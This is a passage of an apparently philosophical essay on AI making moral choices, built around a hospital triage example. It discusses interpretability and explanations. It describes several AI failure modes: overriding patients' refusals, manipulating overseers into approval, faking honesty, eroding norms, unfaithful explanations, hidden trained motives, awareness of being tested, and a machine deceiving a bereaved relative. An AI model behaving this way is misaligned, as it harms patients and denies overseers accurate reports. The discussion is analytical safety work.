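Byrnes fears what sympathy reward would do by itself. A machine driven only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap everyone to a table and attach a heroin drip. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. This is C's case on a larger scale, and Byrnes relies on approval reward to prevent it. He thinks people also have some motive to force such a drip on an unhappy friend, but don't because they take pride in respecting what others want. A machine with both drives might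 be restrained in the same way.

The version of AI that Byrnes likes best would enjoy working out what confuses it and take pride in telling people the truth, even when they didn't want to hear it. It would try to work out how humanity could survive the arrival of superhuman AI, explain the options, and leave the decision to people. Byrnes says he expects this plan to fail, but that the other plans he knows of seem even worse.

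He gives several reasons why sympathy might not protect human interests. A machine might sympathize with the wrong things, caring as little about people as most people do about bacteria, or wasting resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy reward also gives an agent a motive to avoid recognizing suffering. If B's suffering is unpleasant for the computer, it can get relief by finding B a bed, but also by no longer checking B's monitor or by persuading itself that B is comfortable. A machine that did this would not be sympathetic, but engineers might produce one when trying to build a sympathetic machine with sympathy reward.

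Another worry is that the desire for approval may restrain people only because they might get caught. A machine far more capable than its overseers would have little fear of getting caught, or it could manipulate them into approving. Training makes this worse, because seeming honest earns approval just as well as being honest and is probably easier to learn. Byrnes replies that people often take pride in honesty even when nobody could catch them lying, and that some care how they would look to a fictional character, whom they can't manipulate. He concludes that such a motive could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the engineers set it up correctly.

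He also worries that sympathy could lead the computer to erode the hospital's norms gradually. It might never raise C's dose against her wishes, but it could spend twenty years encouraging the hospital to regard wishes like hers as unreasonable. He replies that a machine that valued those norms would notice that it was eroding them and would object.

Byrnes thinks there must be some strength of sympathy that would influence the machine without overwhelming its other motives. Very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so a suitable strength should lie in between. That seems plausible, but a strength that works at first may stop working as the machine gains new abilities. Suppose the machine counts overriding a patient's refusal as 10 units of harm. If the best drug available would relieve 3 units of suffering, the machine will respect the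 refusal. If it later invents a drug that would produce 30 units of pleasure, it will override the refusal, although its motives haven't changed. A balance that engineers had tested in one hospital could therefore fail once the machine had better drugs.

All this rests on a hypothesis about the brain that Byrnes calls a sketch, and nobody has built the kind of machine he describes. But the dangers he identifies don't depend on the details of the circuit. Any machine that treats a person's distress as something to reduce, and has enough power to reduce it, will face C's case sooner or later.

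### Adding rules to sympathy

Engineers could try to address these limits by correcting the machine's partiality with impartial rules, making it respect people's consent, or restricting whom it cares about.

Hume and Smith both thought people could correct their sympathy by taking a more impartial point of view. Persson and Savulescu describe how someone might do this. We don't choose whom we automatically empathise with, but we can deliberately imagine a person's suffering. If a patient's dirty clothes repel us, we can reason that the dirt doesn't make his pain any less bad, and then make the effort to imagine that pain. For a large group, we can imagine one member's suffering and remind ourselves that everyone else's is just as real. Persson and Savulescu admit that this will make our concern less biased but not completely fair.

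Correction could be more thorough in a machine. Engineers could try to set the weight on every patient to 1, and check the result by swapping the descriptions of A and B but not their medical facts. With equal weights, A would get the bed. But an indifferent computer with the same rule would make the same choice, so the rule alone determines this decision. Equal concern for both patients also doesn't settle whether need should take priority over benefit.

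Consent could protect C in two ways. The computer might count her refusal as a reason against raising the dose, but then a good enough drug would outweigh it, as in the example of the 30 units. Or it might not consider raising the dose unless she agreed. The second version is much safer, but it can't come from sympathy, because its purpose is to stop the computer from acting on its sympathy. It also can't require consent from everyone a decision affects, because B never agreed that A should have the bed. The computer needs C's consent because the morphine goes into her body. To make this distinction, the engineers need a view about who should make which decisions.

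The third repair is to choose whom the machine sympathises with. Byrnes is inclined to make it care about people and not animals, and to let animals benefit only as far as people want them to. This sets *w* to 0 in the plan about the hens, so the workers are safe however many hens there are. But the machine would then be indifferent to cruelty to animals unless some person objected, and people have tolerated a great deal of it. Engineers may also fail to limit the machine's sympathy as they intend. If the machine identifies people by their facial expressions and speech, it might sympathise with a talking robot and overlook a patient who cannot speak or move their face.

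A limit like the one that protects C would provide most of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Under such a limit, the machine could not impose a serious loss on anyone without their consent or a decision by a body entitled to impose it, such as a parliament. However much it cared about hens, it could argue for larger cages and help to design them, but it couldn't take the workers' wages to pay for them. The size of *w* would no longer matter much to the workers' safety.

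With these repairs in place, the rules would provide most of people's protection against a sympathetic machine's own excesses. They would have to be strong, because sympathy would push the machine to break them in just the cases where they matter. Batson's participants knew that favouring one person was unfair, and many did it anyway. A machine that cared more about its patients would be more inclined to make an exception for one of them.

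Sympathy would still matter in situations the rules didn't cover. None of the repairs covers ambulances, and the man with chest pains is safer with a computer that has its own reason to care whether he lives. Engineers could measure this benefit by building two computers with the same rules, only one of them sympathetic, and giving both simulated emergencies that the people who wrote the rules had never considered. If the two made the same decisions, the sympathy would be adding nothing. If only the indifferent one took the ambulance without checking who was waiting for it, the hospital would have a good reason to prefer the sympathetic one.

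## The objection that people could not understand a machine's moral reasoning

When the doctors arrive in the morning, they will want to know why the computer gave the bed to A. If they can't understand its reasons, they may not be able to tell whether it chose well. Some people think this is enough to rule out machines that make moral decisions, but a decision can be hard to understand for different reasons.

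### Opaque, too complex or alien

The doctors may find no reasons at all. Suppose the computer is a neural network that turns hundreds of measurements of each patient into a single score. A scored 0.71 and B scored 0.68, so A got the bed. An engineer can print out every multiplication behind the two scores, but nobody can say which facts about the patients made A's score higher.

Another computer might give all its reasons, but too many for a person to take in. Suppose it weighed the interests of 3,000 people and considered how each choice would affect the following week, including which operations the hospital would have to postpone and which new patients might arrive. Its argument would be in plain English, and a doctor could check any line, but it would run to 40,000 pages. At two minutes a page, she would need about 167 eight-hour days to read it, and she would forget the early pages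 before she finished.

A computer might also give a short, clear reason that nobody can recognise as a moral one. Suppose it chose A because A's blood group is rarer, on the principle that rare things deserve protection. The doctors could understand this reason, and even use it to predict the computer's next decision, without seeing why it should count in favour of letting B die. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini imagines robots that show moral concern for people, most animals, and sofas. Their explanation for caring about sofas might make no sense to us. Weizenbaum's claim that computers decide on unacceptable grounds fits this kind of case best.

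People sometimes say they can't understand a machine when they simply disagree with it. Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a detective after a car crash and leaves a child to die because the child was less likely to survive. The detective understands this reason, but he has a familiar kind of moral disagreement with it, because he thinks a decent person would have saved the child anyway.

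The argument against machines runs roughly as follows:

1. People should let a machine make moral decisions only if they can tell whether it makes them well.
2. To tell whether it makes them well, people have to understand its reasons.
3. People can't understand a machine's reasons, because they are opaque, too complex or alien.
4. So people can't tell whether a machine makes moral decisions well.
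5. So people shouldn't let machines make moral decisions.

The first premise is reasonable, at least where the stakes are high. The second is false for some kinds of decision, and whether the third is true depends on the machine.

### When people need reasons

Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards helps with the second premise. Betting has a clear standard, so a bettor with a long record of winners doesn't need to give reasons. Moor added that reasons still matter in betting if there is no record or people don't trust it. Under fuzzy standards, nobody can compile a clear record, so people have to rely much more on reasons.

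MYCIN, the program that recommended drugs for infections, dealt with a mixture of the two. It asked the doctor for laboratory results and worked out which bacteria were probably present. It then asked about the patient's allergies and kidney and liver function before recommending a treatment. Its record could never be completely clear, because experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases. But Moor pointed out that its explanations let doctors check its competence without knowing its record. For example, if a doctor learned that MYCIN had ruled out penicillin because of an allergy the patient didn't have, the doctor could ignore the recommendation.

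This check worked only because MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had actually used. The standards for choosing between A and B are less clear than those for choosing a drug, so the second premise is plausible for that choice. But the doctors need the reasons that produced the decision, and a sensible paragraph may not contain them.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, people can be sure that a result is correct without understanding how anyone reached it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.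 The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it nonstop at ten seconds a line would take more than five years.

But nobody had to read it, because it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported further computer checks that confirmed it. A mathematician can accept the result without understanding how Claude found the proof, but has to trust the checking program and make sure that the last line states the Riemann hypothesis.

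Lean could also check an argument about the hospital bed. Suppose the computer reasons that the bed should go to whoever gains the most from it, that A gains 50 points and B gains 40, and that A should therefore have it. Lean would accept this argument. It would also accept an argument that the bed should go to whoever is most likely to survive with it, that this is B, and that B should therefore have it. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Mathematicians don't prove their axioms either, but they agree on them well enough to work together, while people have no similar agreement about need and benefit.

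Rini makes a similar point using the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, so people could conclude that it had played well. Rini points out that we have no such test for a baffling moral choice. A machine whose moral reasoning went far beyond ours would look to us much like one whose reasoning had gone wrong, and she expects we would shut down either one.

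A computer can have a partial track record on moral decisions, because people agree about many cases. Refusing a bed to anyone with a foreign accent would be a mistake, for example, and a hospital could count how often the computer made mistakes of this kind. If it made none, the hospital would have a reason to trust it more. But the hospital couldn't learn from this record whether need should outweigh benefit, because people disagree about that.

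### Whether people understand their own reasons

The objection would apply to people too if they don't know the reasons for their own moral judgments. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed university students about stories in which someone does something offensive but apparently harmless. In the best known, Julie and Mark, who are brother and sister, have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it a secret. Most of the students said this was wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of a child with a genetic disorder. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled this out, many dropped the reason but kept their judgment. Some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

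Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He thought it showed that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer looks for arguments to support a client.

Edward Royzman and his colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that many people didn't believe that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. Someone who thinks sex between siblings usually damages them has a reason for condemning it, even if an interviewer refuses to accept that reason. Once Royzman's team took such beliefs into account, they found very little dumbfounding. Cillian McHugh and his colleagues later did find dumbfounding in their own experiments, and argued that people who gave harm as their reason often didn't apply it consistently to other cases. Psychologists therefore disagree about how common moral dumbfounding is.

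There is better evidence that people can be wrong about what influenced them. In a study reported in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference. A doctor might similarly say she chose A because A was sicker, when she was also influenced by whose notes she read first.

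In *A moral companion*, Wilks concludes that human action is as opaque as the decisions of machine-learning systems. He proposes a separate program that would gather evidence about a person or a machine and suggest the best explanation of what they did. He compares this to a court, which has to work out why a defendant acted without direct access to the defendant's thoughts. Such a program could be useful, but it might suggest a neat explanation that was false, so people would need to test its explanations too.

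### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

John Zerilli and his colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people, who are opaque too. We accept people's explanations of their decisions in terms of what they believed and wanted, and don't ask which neurons were involved. Zerilli and his colleagues thought the same kind of explanation should usually be enough from a machine. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard is justified for machines in some situations.

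A hospital has good reasons to ask for more evidence about a computer's reasoning than about a doctor's. When a doctor says she chose A because A was sicker, we can guess how she would decide many other cases, because we know a lot about how people think. A computer could give the same reason and then do something no doctor would do when the names are in a different order. A mistake in the program may also affect every hospital that uses it. The extra evidence is easy to get, because engineers can give the computer the same case a thousand times and change one detail each time, which they can't do with a doctor.

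Moor thought good enough performance could establish a computer's competence, but even he warned that a program may perform well in general and still contain hidden errors, so its developers need to look inside it.

These are reasons to test machines more thoroughly than people, but not to insist on complete understanding. If tests showed that irrelevant details often changed the doctors' decisions but never the computer's, it would be strange to prefer the doctors because their explanations sounded more familiar.

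### Whether models give their real reasons

Most current language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. People could read these steps to learn how a model reached its answer if the steps were what produced it, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that we shouldn't assume they were. They call an explanation faithful if it includes everything that causally mattered to the answer and correctly describes how it mattered. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a remembered pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

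Many researchers rely on these explanations anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. They found that 21.7% depended on the written reasoning being a true account of what the model did. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) studied choices similar to the one between A and B. They asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They then added a short cue favouring one group, such as a sentence saying which group the user would prefer to save. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points. Of the statistically significant changes, 17.7% went against the cue, meaning that a cue favouring the old, for example,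 made a model save the young more often.

The researchers later asked models about a sample of their choices, including some from a test of social bias. In 78% of the trials where a cue had backfired in this way, the model correctly identified the cue but said that it had made no difference, much as the shoppers had said about the stockings. Some of these denials may have been true. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 40% to 60%, many of the choices would have been the same without it. But someone who believed all the denials would conclude that the cues had no effect, when they had a large one.

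In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of moral language that AI models use. They gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models and sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stage 1 is about avoiding punishment, stage 4 is about rules and social order, and stages 5 and 6 are about abstract principles.

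| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical for people (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Some models cited high principles in their explanations but chose actions that fitted a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence is mixed. Explanations and choices matched fairly well for most models, and language models sorted the responses into stages. Professional philosophers would presumably also talk about principles most of the time. But almost every model uses elevated moral language about almost every dilemma, so a hospital would learn very little from it.

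The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. They showed other language models a model's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to a similar one, first without its explanation and then with it. They measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

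gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

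However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, killing the men again. The sex of the pedestrians seems to have determined its choices, rather than the reasonable-sounding principle it gave.

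It may be possible to guess when an explanation is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. Other research found that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. A model probably has to write out a long calculation, but it could choose between A and B at once and then write a page of argument that made no difference to its choice. Reasoning might also improve the argument without improving the verdict. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 dilemmas and found that reasoning made their justifications more coherent but could also move their choices further from human norms.

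Some unfairness can't be found in the explanation of a single case. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, gave five models 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. Between 6.2% and 10.6% of the models' independent decisions about urgency differed between the Black and the white version of a patient. When the decisions differed, the Black version usually got the more urgent rating (99 decisions to 11 for Llama). Each decision looked defensible by itself. If something like this happened to B, B's family could study the explanation and find nothing wrong with it. To find the unfairness, someone would have to run the case again with only the patient's race changed.

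### Looking inside the machine

Researchers can also try to study a model's internal workings instead of relying on its explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one attempt to make a language model's internal state readable to people. At any moment, this state is a long list of numbers. Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in English, and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the result is to the original numbers, the more information the description must have preserved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026)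 reports that the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

These descriptions sometimes revealed what a model hadn't written. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, they showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a set of ordinary programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an AI auditor look for it. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

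A hospital could use a tool like this to find out whether its computer was responding to B's accent when it said it was responding to B's blood pressure. But the auditor still missed the hidden motive in more than five out of six attempts. The descriptions also contain mistakes, such as details that weren't in the text the model was reading. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

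Models' reasoning may be getting harder to understand as they improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work but now concentrates on more immediate safety problems. Google DeepMind's team explained a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

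Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, people could understand each neuron and still not understand a decision, just as a doctor could know every word in a 40,000-page argument and still be unable to follow it. Understanding the neurons could make a machine less opaque but leave its reasoning too complex for people to follow.

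### The right to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. Wilks complained that the EU was demanding explanations from machine-learning systems when nobody knew how to produce them systematically.

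The EU's Court of Justice ruled on part of this argument in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used the personal data to reach its result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result.

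The hospital could explain its decision to B's family by telling them that B would have got the bed if B's chance of surviving without it had been 35% instead of 50%, since B would then have gained more than A. It could find this out by running the case again with the lower figure, even if the computer were completely opaque. The EU's AI Act created a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems, such as those for emergency triage, played in a decision.

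This kind of explanation can help B's family find a mistake in the data. It also shows them which facts affected the computer's decision, but not whether those facts should have affected it. If the computer had chosen A because of A's rare blood group, the hospital could tell the family exactly which blood group B would have needed, but they would still have no acceptable reason for B's death.

### Taking a machine's word for it

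Suppose the computer has done well on every case people agree about, and it now recommends giving A the bed but can't explain why. People believe mechanics and weather forecasters without understanding their reasons, so perhaps the doctors should believe the computer.

Many philosophers think something is wrong with accepting a moral conclusion in this way. In an example from Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor enjoys eating meat until a reliable friend tells her that it is wrong. She believes her friend and doesn't think about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. She can't explain it or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather. Hills also thinks that acting well includes acting for the reasons that make an action right, and Eleanor doesn't have those reasons.

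Paulina Sliwa defended moral testimony in 2012. People often ask friends for moral advice, and this can be the responsible thing to do. Someone who is too angry to judge fairly may do better to trust a calmer friend's judgment than her own.

Sliwa's view seems right for a single emergency. If a doctor unfairly denied B the bed, it wouldn't help B that the doctor understood her own reasons. Over many nights, though, a hospital needs the kind of understanding that Eleanor lacks. Doctors who accepted a thousand unexplained verdicts wouldn't know how to deal with a new kind of case, and might not notice if the computer's judgment got worse. The angry person also has good evidence that her friend is wise, because she has known the friend for years and they share most of their values. The hospital has no comparable evidence about how well its computer weighs need against benefit.

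### Reasons that are not ours

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, sees the alien nature of a machine's moral reasoning as a reason to build such machines, while the objection assumes it is a fault. People correct their biases by comparing their views with other people's, but this can't remove a bias that all humans share. Gudmunsen says that asking more humans to fix it is like "trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". A machine with values of its own might notice mistakes that no human would. Gudmunsen also cites evidence that groups can solve problems better when their members think in different ways.

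For a machine to have this value, its moral nature has to be its own. Gudmunsen therefore thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve, because agents that people design will generally not be autonomous. Rini suggests almost the opposite, that we should train machines to share our judgments and not let them teach themselves morality. But she also sees a problem in expecting machines to have the same morality as us when their natures are so different.

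Gudmunsen is right that a strange moral claim may be true. Many slave owners would have found it absurd that their slaves were their equals, but opponents of slavery could argue for equality from principles the owners already accepted. We might likewise learn from the robots if they could explain why sofas matter in terms of something we care about. If they could never do so, we could not tell whether they had discovered something or were defective.

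We could also get most of this benefit without giving a machine any power. A computer that argued for protecting rare blood groups could publish its argument for people to consider, without deciding who gets the bed. Then nobody would die because its argument was bad.

### A sympathetic explanation

A sympathetic computer would probably seem much less alien. It would want A and B to live, and doctors would recognise most of the reasons it gave. Rini describes a pianist with gangrene in her hand who says she would rather die than have it amputated. A robot surgeon needs to understand why someone might feel this way and to explain its decision in terms that make sense to people. A machine that cared about the pianist's good would have a reason to find out what playing means to her. Even if it protected sofas because it thought they could suffer, we would understand its worry and could argue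 with it about whether sofas feel anything.

Sympathy wouldn't make the computer's process easier to follow. Functional sympathy would be another state of the same network, made up of the same kind of numbers. The computer's reasoning might even become more complex. A nurse can explain her choice briefly partly because she can think about only a few people at once, but a computer that cared about all 3,000 people affected might give a reason for each of them. Felt sympathy wouldn't help either, since people have feelings and still misreport what influenced them.

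People might also be less likely to question a sympathetic computer's mistakes. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, so the computer underestimated how much B would gain from the bed. B dies, and the computer writes to B's daughter about how frightened B was, how hard it looked for another bed, and how much it regrets that it couldn't save both patients. Even if all of this is true, the letter may make her less likely to ask about the blood samples than a printout of two scores would.

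The computer's concern for her might make its explanation less honest. It could predict that she would suffer if she learned that B had a 90% chance of surviving with the bed, and so might tell her that nothing could have been done. Kind doctors are sometimes tempted to do the same. The hospital should therefore send her the figures with the letter, and have someone who wrote neither check the blood samples.
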